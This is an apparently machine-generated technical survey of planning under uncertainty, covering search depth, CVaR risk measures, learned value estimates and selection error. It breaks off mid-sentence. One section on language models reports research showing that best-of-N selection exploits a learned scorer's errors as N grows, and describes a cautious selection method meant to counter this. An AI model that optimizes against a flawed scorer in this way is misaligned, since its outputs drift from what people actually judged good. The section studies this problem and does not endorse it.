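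Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*, prove the same rate for any fixed finite p in a version that shares information between paths. A robot that goes left and then up may reach the same square as one that goes up and then left. An ordinary search tree treats these as two positions and evaluates each separately. The new version merges them, but only when both paths have the same length, because a square with ten moves left may be worth more than the same square with two. Merging regardless of length saves more memory but can introduce an error that more simulations don't remove. In tests on planning problems with chance events, the new version needed fewer simulations than the methods it was compared with.

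These guarantees do not cover errors in the values assigned at the edge of the search. The 1/√n error of Tran and colleagues is measured against the best value the program could calculate by searching H stages ahead and using playouts to estimate the value of what follows. The true value may differ from that by up to γᴴ times the largest error in the playout values, where γ is the weight on a reward that comes one stage later. Running more simulations at the same H does not reduce this difference. With γ = 0.95, the factor γᴴ is 0.36 for H = 20 and 0.08 for H = 50.

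*Depth or Description* (Sengupta, 2026) shows how much the edge value can matter. The planner may buy answers to questions before it predicts a hidden label. It earns 1 for a correct prediction, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. Sengupta tested two versions of UCT. The first valued each new position as if the planner had to stop and predict immediately. The second valued it by continuing with a simple policy that looks one question ahead. With 4,096 simulated steps per decision and the best exploration constant for each version, the first averaged 0.002 and the second 0.029. An exact search three questions ahead earned 0.065, so both versions fell well short of what was achievable.

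### When deeper search gives worse decisions

Chess programs tend to play better when they search deeper. From 1979 onwards, Dana Nau described game trees where searching deeper leads to worse play, and called them pathological.

A simple model shows how errors can build up. Each position has two moves, and the player to move wins if at least one of them leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Suppose that results are independent across positions and that the player to move has a winning position 61.8% of the time, the only proportion that stays the same at every level of such a tree. The program misjudges 5% of the positions where its lookahead stops, regardless of their depth. It then applies the same winning rule level by level back to the root.

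| Levels searched | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misjudging the root | 5% | 7.3% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. The program must judge both correctly to see that the position is lost, so the chance of error nearly doubles at each such step. Errors matter less in winning positions, where the program can misjudge one winning move and still notice another, but small errors still grow overall by a factor of about 1.5 for every two levels.

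Real games rarely behave like this, because they break the model's assumptions. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) found no pathology in similar trees where the result built up gradually along each path, so that neighbouring positions tended to have similar values. *On the Nature of Pathology in Game Searching* (Pearl, 1983) pointed to games that can end early. A deeper search finds more of these endings and values them without error. Judgements of positions may also become more reliable closer to the end of the game. In the model above, deeper search starts to help if every two extra levels remove more than about a third of the errors in valuing the positions where the search stops.

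Ke's example planner did worse with more foresight because its aggregator mixed the maximum and the average, not because of errors at the edge of its search. Sengupta gives an example in which deeper search does worse even without such an aggregator. A planner must ask four free questions about five yes-or-no features before it predicts a label, and it replans after every answer. At the start, the expected number of correct predictions is 24 out of 29 when the planner searches two questions ahead and 27 when it searches three ahead. When it carries out these policies, it gets all 29 right with the two-question search and 28 with the three-question search.

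Under a time limit, a deeper search can also do worse than a shallower one because of what it falls back on when it runs out of time. Sengupta's original three-question planner fell back on a one-question search whenever it failed to finish evaluating any candidate. With a limit of 4,096 simulated steps, it did worse than a two-question search by 0.028 on one set of problems and was 38 percentage points less accurate on another. The repaired planner completed the two-question search first and kept its decision unless the deeper search found something better. It never did worse than the two-question search in these tests, and with 32,768 steps it did better by 0.033.

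Finally, a deeper search relies more on the planner's model of the world. On a dataset of iris flowers, which Sengupta's model fitted badly, searching one question ahead scored 0.51, while searching two or three ahead scored 0.45. Across nine real datasets, searching three questions ahead instead of two raised the score by 0.010 on average, with a confidence interval from −0.013 to 0.032, so the third question may have added nothing.

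A planner must look far enough ahead when a step has value only in combination with later ones. Suppose the label depends on whether the number of ones among three hidden bits is odd. Knowing two of the bits leaves both answers equally likely, so a planner that looks two questions ahead finds no reason to ask anything. If each question carries a penalty of 0.03, a planner that looks three ahead calculates that asking all three is worth 0.91. A curved average over the values within two questions would not help, because they are all zero.

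### The average of the worst cases

All the programs so far aim for the best average result. Designers of cautious planners often replace the average with CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, which is the average result over the worst stated fraction of cases. If X is a loss and α is that fraction, then

CVaR(X) = min over w of { w + E[max(X − w, 0)]/α }

The best w is the loss at which the worst cases begin, and the second term adds the average amount by which losses in those cases exceed w. Suppose a plan loses 10 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. The worst 10% of cases consist of the 4% with a loss of 10 and another 6% with no loss, so their average loss, the CVaR at 10%, is 4. CVaR depends on both the size and the frequency of bad outcomes. It equals the average loss over all cases when α = 100% and approaches the worst-case loss as α shrinks.

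CVaR gives extra weight to the lowest-ranked branches, so it isn't a curved average. For two equally likely branches, CVaR at 75% gives the worse one twice the weight of the better one. That is the cautious rule that failed Ke's regrouping condition, because its result depends on how the tree groups the endings. The grouping makes no difference if a planner applies CVaR once to all the endings.

A planner has to decide whether to apply CVaR once, to the total over the whole path, or again at every step. Suppose each of two independent steps has a 10% chance of losing 1. The total loss is 2 with probability 1%, 1 with probability 18% and 0 otherwise. The worst 10% of paths are the 1% that lose 2 and half of the 18% that lose 1, so whole-path CVaR at 10% is (0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 1.1.

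A planner that works backwards instead starts with the worst 10% of outcomes at the last step, where the loss is always 1. It adds this 1 to the losses at the step before, takes the worst 10% again and gets 2, which in effect values the problem by its worst 1% of paths. This method is called nested or iterated CVaR. The table compares it with the whole-path version and with the entropic value, which is the curved average with an exponential f, written here as a loss.

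| Number of steps | Expected loss | Whole-path CVaR at 10% | Nested CVaR at 10% | Entropic, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.85 | 10 | 2.47 |

Using nested CVaR over ten steps amounts to planning for every step to go wrong, which has a probability of one in ten billion. Whole-path CVaR gets closer to the expected loss, in relative terms, as the number of steps grows, because better luck on some steps tends to offset bad luck on others.

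The curved average avoids this compounding. When the planner moves back one step, it applies f to the subtree's value, which cancels the f⁻¹ from the step before, and averages again. Only the last f⁻¹ remains, so the result is the same as averaging f once over all the paths, weighted by their probabilities, and then applying f⁻¹. When losses arise along the way, as they do here, this requires an exponential or straight-line f. The entropic loss then grows by 0.247 with each independent step.

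An entropic planner can't reproduce whole-path CVaR, though. It would need a θ of about 5 to match the 1.1 over two steps, but about 2.4 to match the 2.85 over ten. A designer who sets θ using short problems will get a planner that is more cautious than intended in long ones.

### Keeping to a cautious plan

Whole-path CVaR also has a defect, which is that a planner using it may prefer to deviate from its own plan. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of breaking. If it breaks, the planner can repair it, for a loss of 6, or take a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and losing nothing. If it doesn't break, there is no loss.

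At the start, the worst 10% of cases are those in which the machine breaks. Planning to gamble gives an average loss of 5 in those cases and planning to repair gives 6, so the planner intends to gamble. Once the machine has broken, the planner looks at the worst 10% of what can still happen. The gamble now has a CVaR of 10, so the planner chooses the repair instead. It changes its plan because it applies the same 10% to a different set of cases. It could see everything from the start, whereas Ke's planner revises its plans because it sees further.

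A rule is consistent over time if the plan that is best at the start is still best at every later point, whatever has happened. Nested CVaR has this property. A planner using it values the broken machine at 6 from the start, plans to repair it and does so. The entropic value is also consistent. A planner using it follows its original plan, which is to repair when θ = 2 and to gamble when θ = 0.05.

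A planner could also carry out the whole-path plan, but it would have to keep track of how much of its original worst fraction of cases still lies ahead, or of how much it has lost so far. Once the machine breaks, for example, the planner is already in the worst 10% of cases, so it should judge what follows by the plain average and accept the gamble. Keeping track makes the calculation much larger, which is the main reason designers use the nested version even though it measures something different.

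Consistency is therefore a weak argument for any particular degree of caution. A planner that always assumes the worst is consistent over time, and so is one that ignores risk. Consistency rules out plans that depend on later choices the planner will refuse to make.

### Cautious planners in practice

Sengupta tested a planner with a nested risk term and found that mild caution could make bad outcomes worse. At every step, the planner values an uncertain result at (1 − μ) times its average plus μ times its average over the worst cases. It ignores risk when μ = 0 and considers only the worst cases when μ = 1.

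In his worked example, acting yields 1 in safe conditions and −1 in risky ones, and there is a 10% chance that conditions are risky. The planner can first use a probe, which subtracts 0.02 from the result. The probe reads "calm" 90% of the time in safe conditions and 50% of the time in risky ones, and otherwise reads "alarm". The planner uses μ = 0.5 and the worst 20% of cases. Acting immediately is worth 0.4. The probe has an 86% chance of reading "calm", after which acting is worth 0.651. If it reads "alarm", the planner waits and gets 0.

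If the planner averages these two values, the probe is worth 0.54 and the planner uses it. If the planner applies the risk rule to them as well, the probe is worth only 0.358, because the rule penalises the gap between 0.651 and 0. The planner then acts without probing. Yet probing would cut the chance of a loss of about 1 from 10% to 5%, and would improve the average over the worst 10% of outcomes from −1 to −0.52. Acting immediately is still defensible by the planner's own standard, the average over the worst 20% of outcomes, which is 0 without the probe and −0.22 with it.

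Sengupta then ran 300 random problems with a rare bad state, a bold action that loses heavily in that state, a hedge, and sensors that cost money. With μ = 0.25, applying the risk rule at every step lowered the average over the worst 10% of outcomes by about 0.10, compared with averaging the later values. It also raised the chance of losing at least half the maximum by a third. The planner used the sensors less and took the bold action unprotected. With μ = 0.5 and the worst 5% of cases, the worst outcomes improved by 0.02 to 0.04, and the overall average fell by a similar amount. With μ = 1 and the worst 5%, the planner always waited.

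These problems were built to contain a rare disaster and a useful sensor, so they don't show how often mild caution backfires elsewhere. But the mechanism is general. Information is valuable because it separates good prospects from bad ones, and a nested rule counts that separation as risk. Similarly, a concave f penalised the spread among options the planner would be free to choose between.

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, built planners that use only nested CVaR. The planners work on POMDPs, which are problems where the planner can't observe the true state, so it keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state. They compute an action's value by adding its expected immediate cost to the CVaR of the values of the beliefs that might follow.

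The planners that use conditional value at risk (CVaR) had to drop random playouts. A program can update an average with each new result and forget the earlier ones, but CVaR depends on the whole distribution of results. These planners instead follow each simulated path to a fixed depth, count everything past that depth as zero, and recalculate CVaR over the branches on the way back. The problems have a fixed number of steps, so counting the rest as zero is harmless if the search reaches the last step, but a search that stops earlier ignores any later danger.

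In two navigation and pursuit tasks, with α = 10% and 200 runs per planner, adding caution to the planners lowered nested CVaR by 17% to 51%. Nested CVaR is the quantity that the cautious planners were designed to reduce. It was estimated over three steps with only five samples at each, so the worst 10% was just the worst sample. The result shows that the planners reduce this quantity, but not that they reduce the worst losses over a whole run.

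Pariente and Indelman also prove a limit on the estimation error after a finite number of samples. The error shrinks as the number of sampled branches grows, but the bound contains a factor that compounds in the same way as nested CVaR itself. With m steps to go, part of the bound is

m + (m − 1)/α + (m − 2)/α² + … + 1/αᵐ⁻¹

For three steps, this is 6 when α = 100% and 123 when α = 10%. For ten steps and α = 10%, it is about 1.2 billion. The guarantee is therefore useless at the ten-step horizon of the experiments, though the planners may still be accurate there.

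Later in the year, *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applied caution at a different point in the calculation. At each step, the planner takes the CVaR of the immediate cost over the states it might be in now, then averages over the future as usual. If there is a 5% chance that the current state has a cost of 100, and the cost is otherwise 0, the expected cost is 5 but the CVaR at α = 10% is 50. Any planner that works with averages can adopt this rule by changing only how it calculates the immediate cost. The factor 1/α then enters the error bound once instead of compounding with depth.

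The new rule was compared with ordinary and nested planners in four tasks, with 500 runs each. In a pursuit task, danger zones gave a reward of 10 with probability 90% and a loss of 90 with probability 10%. Their expected value was therefore zero, which gave an ordinary planner no reason to avoid them. One ordinary planner averaged 4.03 steps per run in these zones. The average fell to 0.04 with CVaR on the immediate cost and to 0.02 with nested CVaR.

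The price of caution was clearest in a task where the planner had to push an object past an obstacle.

| Planner (POMCPOW version) | Collisions per run | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.79 | 64% |
| Nested CVaR | 2.18 | 71% |
| CVaR on immediate cost | 1.66 | 33% |

CVaR on the immediate cost gave the fewest collisions but reached the goal about half as often as the ordinary planner. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the choice of α, since the route to the goal runs close to the obstacle. For someone who needs the object delivered, nested CVaR looks better here, because it collided less and reached the goal more often than the ordinary planner. But with another base planner, nested CVaR did worse than the ordinary version on both measures. The comparison also favours the new rule, because Pariente and Indelman tuned every planner to do well on that rule's own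 measure of cost, although collision counts are a more neutral test.

The new rule doesn't directly control the worst totals, and Pariente and Indelman warn that it may understate them when losses are strongly linked over time. Suppose a vehicle has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, which the planner will discover before any losses occur. A faulty vehicle then loses 1 at each of ten steps, and a sound one loses nothing. Because the planner already knows the vehicle's state, CVaR at each step equals the actual loss. Averaged over the two cases, the total is 1, the same as for a planner with no caution, even though the worst 10% of paths lose 10.

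The rule can also overstate risk. Suppose that at each of ten steps, a planner has an independent 10% chance of being in a hidden state that adds a loss of 1. The rule adds up ten worst cases and gets 10, while whole-path CVaR is 2.85. The same planner can therefore be far too cautious about scattered small risks and not cautious at all about one large fault that affects everything after it.

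## Learned value estimates at the edge of the lookahead

A planner that faces many similar problems can learn what usually follows a given position. It can then end its search with a value estimate, a learned guess at what the rest is worth, instead of averaging over branches it cannot see. Modern Go programs and many robots work this way. But learned estimates contain errors, and a planner that searches for the highest estimate tends to find the places where the errors are large.

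### Learning from returns and from later predictions

In the simplest method, the planner records the return that followed each state and trains a function, usually a neural network, to predict it. The return from a state is the sum of all the rewards that follow it, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor.

A single return can depend on a lot of luck, and the planner must wait until the end of a run to calculate it. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate after every step instead, using the planner's own next prediction:

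V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current state, r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. Suppose the planner values a state at 4, collects a reward of 1 and reaches a state that it values at 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 4 to 4.15. Because the target includes the next state's estimated value, an error in that estimate can spread to the states before it.

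A value learned from returns depends on how the agent that generated the data made its choices. If that agent always took the 3 on reaching {0, 1.5, 3}, the estimate for that subtree will approach 3. If it picked at random, the estimate will approach 1.5, the value that Ke's rule gives with a linear f. The data therefore replace Ke's assumption about later choices, but only if the planner will choose the way that agent did.

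Bejjani, Papallas and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter*, had to deal with this mismatch. Their robot pushes an object to a target without disturbing the objects around it. An existing planner, too slow for real-time use, solved many simulated problems, and a network learned from its plans. The robot then picked the h actions that maximised

rewards over the next h steps + γʰ × estimate at the state reached

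The robot carried out the first action, observed the result and planned again. The network had learned the value of following the old planner's plans, so Bejjani and colleagues then trained it further by reinforcement learning, or learning from trial and error, to estimate the value of what the robot would actually do.

The old plans also contained no information about actions the planner had rejected. The network still produced values for them, and some were higher than the value of the chosen action. Every step had a reward of −1, so without discounting, a chosen action five steps from the goal was worth −5. If the network valued a rejected action at −5 or higher, the training target treated it as k steps further from the goal than the chosen action, which gives −8 for k = 3. Even with this correction, following the network's values directly succeeded much less often than searching a few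 steps ahead first.

### How much a wrong estimate can lose

Suppose the estimate is within ε of the true optimal value in every state. If the planner has an exact model of the next h steps and replans after each one, it loses at most

2γʰε/(1 − γ)

compared with perfect play. To see why, start at the edge of the lookahead, where the error is at most ε. Taking maximums and expected values on the way back never enlarges the error, and each step multiplies it by γ, so the value of each first action is wrong by at most γʰε. In the worst case, the planner overrates the action it picks by that amount and underrates the best action by the same amount, which loses 2γʰε. It can make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted total of a loss repeated forever is the loss divided by 1 − γ. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) states the version for h = 1.

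With γ = 0.99, the guarantee improves slowly.

| Steps of lookahead, h | γʰ | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 198ε |
| 10 | 0.904 | 181ε |
| 50 | 0.605 | 121ε |
| 100 | 0.366 | 73ε |
| 200 | 0.134 | 27ε |
| 500 | 0.007 | 1.3ε |

If every reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, because 100 is the most that any policy can earn. With ε = 1, which seems accurate on that scale, the bound falls below 100 only once h reaches 69.

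Actual losses are usually much smaller than the bound, which assumes that the errors mislead the planner as badly as possible at every step. Errors can change a choice only if they differ between the futures being compared. An estimate that is too high by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because it raises the value of every action equally.

A planner that carries out all h steps before replanning relies on the estimate less often, and loses at most 2γʰε/(1 − γʰ). For h = 10, the bound is 19ε instead of 181ε. But the planner can't correct its course during those steps, so this works only if the model is accurate. *TD-M(PC)²* and *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) both give bounds of this form with an extra term for model errors.

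### When a shorter horizon is better

If the planner learned its model from data, looking further ahead reduces the error from ignoring later rewards but adds error from the model's inaccuracies. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies a planner that will be judged with a discount factor of, for example, 0.99 but may plan with a lower discount factor, γ. The planning horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ), which is about 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 100 for γ = 0.99.

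For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the loss becomes

(100 − H) + 2xH²

where x measures how poor the data are. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it shrinks as H grows. The second is the loss from trusting a faulty model, and it grows with the square of H. If n is the number of observations of each action in each state, x is proportional to 1/√n, apart from a factor that depends on how many policies the planner might end up choosing.

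If that factor is held at its largest value, the bound is lowest at H = 1/(4x). For a problem with ten states and two actions, at 95% confidence, this gives a horizon of about 10 steps with 10,000 observations per action and about 19 with 40,000. The bound still allows a loss of 95 in the first case and 90 in the second, so it is nearly useless as a guarantee, but it shows why the best horizon grows with the amount of data.

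Jiang and colleagues explain the second term as overfitting. With γ = 0, the planner considers only immediate rewards, so only one policy can look best, whatever the model predicts about later states. As γ approaches 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could look best under some model, so noise in the data can lead the planner to more wrong policies.

They tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size. With data from 5 to 50 short runs, the best planning γ averaged less than 0.65, a horizon of under three steps, even though they scored every policy at γ = 0.99. The best γ rose with more data. The horizon was probably this short partly because each action in the random problems leads to one of five states and its effects fade quickly. In a separate test, they gave UCT an exact simulator but limited the number of simulated runs. An intermediate search depth worked best, and that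 depth increased as the number of runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

A planner can choose γ by cross-validation. It learns a model from part of the data, then tests the resulting policies on a model learned from the rest. In the random problems, this performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every data size.

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) relates the best horizon to the structure of the problem. If actions have little effect on which states come next, a planner loses little by ignoring the future. A product recommendation system might be an example, if one recommendation doesn't affect the next. The paper's bound is tighter than that of Jiang and colleagues when the learned model is good enough, and its results suggest that short horizons are especially useful when the planner can't observe the full state.

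Lowering γ is a crude correction because it applies equally to every state and action. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, for several temporal-difference methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a penalty to the training objective. Rathnam and Parbhoo (2024) show that it makes the planner act as if all actions were closer in value than the data imply. Because this works badly when the data cover some actions much better than others, Rathnam and Parbhoo set the correction separately for each action in each state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead adjusts the horizon, planning further in states where the model's accumulated error is small.

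Recent planners with learned models still use short horizons. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, results on three tasks were 9% to 86% worse than at the planner's usual 6 steps, and planning took three to five times as long.

A model's one-step accuracy isn't enough to determine how far ahead to plan with it. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of a model on one navigation task and found that the version with the best one-step accuracy performed worst on distant goals. The versions also differed in how much past information they used, which may explain the result.

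### Selection error

Noise in value estimates can make a bad option look best, just as noise in a model can make a bad policy look best. Suppose ten options are equally good, and the planner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the planner picks the highest, which is 1.54 too high on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

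When the options really are equal, the planner gets less than it estimated, but no other choice would have been better. The error does harm when a good option with a reliable estimate competes with many uncertain ones. In the table, the reliable option is certain to be worth 1, and the uncertain options are all actually worth 0.

| Number of uncertain options | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that the planner rejects the sure 1 |
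|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | over 99.99% |

A planner that searches more widely without improving its estimates can therefore make worse decisions. This problem differs from the one in the pathological game trees described earlier, where errors grew as the search went deeper.

James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the optimizer's curse in 2006, proposed correcting each estimate before comparing them. If the true values of options like these have mean m and variance τ², and the estimate's error has variance σ², the corrected value is

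m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

With m = 0 and τ = 1, an estimate of 3 with σ = 2 becomes 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with σ = 0.5 becomes 1.2, so the second option is now the better choice. If all the errors have the same variance, the correction doesn't change the order of the options, but it still removes the disappointment.

This correction raises low estimates as well as lowering high ones, so it isn't pessimism. The corrected value is the planner's best estimate after accounting for what such options are usually worth. If m and τ are right, the option with the highest corrected value will, on average, be worth what the planner expects. But a planner facing an unfamiliar kind of option may have no good basis for choosing m and τ.

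Selection error is worse when a planner learns from its own predictions. Q-learning, a widely used method, learns a value Q for each action in each state, and its target is

r + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

Taking the maximum over estimated action values tends to select an overrated action, and the update passes the overestimate back to the previous state. If each step adds a selection error of 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the overestimate can build up to 9.9.

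In 2010, Hado van Hasselt demonstrated the effect with roulette. A player could walk away or make any of 170 bets, which lose about five cents per dollar on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning with a standard learning rate still valued a one-dollar bet at more than $20. Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates learned from different experience. The agent uses one set to pick an action and the other to value it, so luck that made the action look good in the first set doesn't inflate its value in the second. The method can underestimate values instead, because the action that looks best in the first set is sometimes inferior.

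Van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver later applied this idea to a program that learned to play 49 Atari games. The program's median score across the games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The overestimates had therefore been affecting the program's play as well as its predictions.

### Two kinds of pessimism

Many designers go further than Smith and Winkler and value an option below their best estimate of it. A common rule is to use a lower confidence bound, such as the estimate minus two standard errors. Like the concave f of earlier sections, this bound reduces values, but it penalises the planner's uncertainty about the average outcome rather than spread among the outcomes.

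Suppose option A has given a reward of 0 in half of 10,000 trials and 3 in the other half. Option B gives a fixed reward, but the planner has never tried it and estimates the reward at 1.4, with a standard error of 0.4.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated average | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Entropic value of the outcomes, θ = 2 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Estimate minus two standard errors | 1.47 | 0.6 |

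The entropic planner chooses B, and the planner that uses the lower bound chooses A. The entropic planner would still choose B if it counted the uncertainty about B's payment as part of B's spread, since B would then be worth 1.24. More data would shrink the gap between B's estimate and its lower bound, but no amount of data would raise A's entropic value, because A pays 0 half the time.

A curved average can also penalise ignorance if a planner applies it to different estimates of the same option. The smooth model of Klibanoff and colleagues does this when it averages over the estimates of advisers who disagree about the probabilities. A designer therefore has to decide what to average over before choosing how sharply to curve f.

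### Corrections and their measured effects

Taking the lower of two estimates is the simplest pessimistic correction. If each has an independent standard normal error, the lower one is 0.56 too low on average. With ten equally good options, picking the one whose lower estimate is highest overestimates its value by about 0.7, compared with 1.54 when each option has a single estimate. With two options, the method overcorrects, and the value is about 0.1 too low.

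Scott Fujimoto and colleagues used this correction in TD3, a 2018 method for training simulated robots. On a four-legged robot, removing it cut the average score from about 4,190 to 850. On a simulated cheetah, the score was slightly higher without it (9,790 versus 9,530). The benefit depends heavily on the task.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained to estimate the same values. The designer uses the lowest estimate of each option to offset the planner's choice of the highest-valued option, and a larger ensemble allows a stronger correction. If the errors are independent and normal, the lowest of 10 estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 500 is 3.04 below it. These are the selection errors given earlier with the sign reversed.

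Such strong corrections are mainly useful for learning from fixed data, because a planner that can't try an overrated action never gets the poor result that would lower its estimate. Gaon An and colleagues found in 2021 that taking the lowest estimate in an ensemble worked well on such problems but needed as many as 500 networks on one task. Training the networks to differ more cut the number needed to about a tenth.

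Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a training penalty instead of an ensemble. The penalty lowers the values of actions the planner would otherwise choose and raises the values of actions that appear in the data. Kumar and colleagues reported that the method often collected two to five times as much reward as earlier methods trained on the same data. Bejjani and colleagues' correction to rejected actions was a simpler version of the same idea.

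Networks in an ensemble that are trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and adding more networks doesn't fix this. Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019), in *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, trained simulated robots in worlds that changed without warning. They noted that after a change the networks' estimates could be badly wrong while still agreeing with each other. So their planner also compared the networks' estimate with a value calculated from its current plan, and planned further ahead when the two differed. Agreement is equally weak evidence of accuracy when rare events are missing from all the networks' training data.

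### Optimism and the limits of pessimism

When a planner can learn from its own actions, overrating an uncertain option has an advantage over underrating it. Trying an overrated option will correct the estimate, but the planner may never try a good option that it underrates, so the error can persist. This is why UCT gives a bonus to branches it has rarely visited.

The planner of Lu and colleagues combines the estimates V₁, …, Vₙ of its ensemble with the formula

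(1/κ) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(κVᵢ)]

In this formula, the positive number κ sets the degree of optimism, not the lookahead depth. The result is the entropic value with θ = −κ, applied to estimates instead of outcomes. For estimates of 1, 1.5 and 2, it is 1.65 when κ = 2, while the cautious version with θ = 2 gives 1.35.

In the paper's most unstable test environment, a hopping robot had to match a target speed that changed without notice, and nobody reset it when it fell over. The paper's planner averaged a reward of 0.48 per step. A planner that used similar optimism but always planned to the full horizon got 0.57, a short-horizon planner got −0.30 and TD3 got −2.42. These results support combining search with learned values, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from optimism. A planner must also be able to survive its mistakes to explore by trial. If it can't, it may do better to ask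 someone who already knows the answer.

With fixed data, there is no longer an argument for trying uncertain options, but Chenjun Xiao and colleagues showed in 2021 that the case for pessimism is weaker than it seems. They studied a single choice among several options, using rules that add a multiple of the uncertainty to each estimate, subtract a multiple, or ignore the uncertainty. All of these rules are minimax optimal, meaning that their worst-case loss shrinks with more data as fast as any rule's can.

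For example, suppose a planner can take a sure 0.5 or an option worth either 0 or 1. It has observed the option's value once, with standard normal error. The table shows the average loss from choosing wrongly.

| Rule for the uncertain option | If it is worth 0 | If it is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate − 2 | 0.003 | 0.47 |
| Estimate | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Estimate + 2 | 0.47 | 0.003 |

Pessimism does very well if the uncertain option is bad and very badly if it is good, and optimism does the reverse. Xiao and colleagues proved that any rule that performs optimally in one environment does arbitrarily worse than some other rule in a different environment.

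One criterion does favour pessimism. Under this criterion, a rule needs to do well mainly on problems where the data allow a good estimate of the best option's value. That is reasonable if the data come from a competent person, who will have chosen good options often. But if that person avoided the best option, pessimism will keep the planner away from it too.

### Language models that search against a scorer

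Systems built on language models often choose among answers in a similar way. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N answers, a learned scorer rates each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A larger N makes it more likely that the answers include a good one, but also that they include one the scorer overrates.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022 by training small scorers to imitate a larger one that stood in for human judgement. As N grew, the small scorer's score kept rising, while the large scorer's score could rise at first and then fall. The large scorer's score roughly followed d(a − bd), where a and b are positive constants and d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N. Since d rises only from 1.2 at N = 10 to 2.4 at N = 1,000, the harm from a wider search builds up slowly.

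In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N can get worse as N grows, and proposed a more pessimistic way to select an answer. Their method gives each sampled answer a weight of max(score − λ, 0) and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. It sets λ so that the average weight equals a chosen level of caution. If the scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the average weight is 0.2, λ is 0.43, and the method returns the top answer 58% of the time, the second 33% and the third 8%.

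Spreading the choice in this way limits how much the system relies on any one score. If the scorer is accurate on average over the model's usual answers, its errors can do great harm only when the system favors a few unusual answers. Huang and colleagues prove that their method's performance doesn't deteriorate as N grows. The designer still has to choose how cautious to make the system, and a cautious system will sometimes return a worse answer when the scorer was right.

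### Bounding a learned value in robot navigation

*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that plan about a second ahead and use a pessimistic value estimate. Their networks estimate the remaining cost of reaching the goal, so the pessimistic choice is an upper bound. To represent uncertainty, the planner switches off a random 10% of the network's internal units each time it simulates a path, so the estimate differs from path to path. It then calculates upper bounds, each with 95% confidence, on the expected cost and on the chance of breaking a safety constraint. It also requires the upper bound on the remaining cost at the end of the plan to be lower than the estimated remaining cost now, so the robot should make progress.

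The first tests of the planner used a simulated model car in 100 cluttered environments and 100 environments with traps that block the direct route. The remaining runs in the table got stuck.

| Controller | Clutter: reached goal | Clutter: broke a constraint | Traps: reached goal | Traps: broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no planning | 90% | 7% | 82% | 16% |
| Ordinary planner, learned value | 70% | 23% | 55% | 36% |
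| Bounded planner, distance to goal | 76% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Bounded planner, learned value | 97% | 0% | 93% | 0% |

The learned value kept the car out of traps that lay beyond its lookahead, and the bounds kept it away from obstacles. The ordinary planner used the same learned value and did worse than the policy with no planning, as one would expect if its search was exploiting errors.

When Polevoy and colleagues left out the uncertainty about the learned value, the expected cost exceeded its supposed upper bound in 65% of planning steps. When they included it, the cost never exceeded the bound. But they calculated the expected cost from the same network with random units switched off, so the test shows only that the bound covers the network's own spread of estimates, not that this spread covers the true cost. The guarantees also apply only to each short plan, not to the whole journey.

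The second robot was a small aeroplane with a depth camera. It reached the goal in eight of ten real environments, while the learned policy alone and a planner that built a map each reached it in four. In simulation, it succeeded in 90% of runs when each search started from the path that the learned policy would take, but in only 3% when the search started from the planner's own previous plan. Polevoy and colleagues suspect that the value estimates were unreliable on those other paths, because the network had learned mostly from states that the policy visits.

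## Rare catastrophic losses

A value estimate can be accurate on nearly every run and still leave out the outcome that should decide the choice. Suppose a continuation is worth 0 unless a disaster happens, and the disaster has probability p and loses L. The plain average is −pL, and the entropic value is

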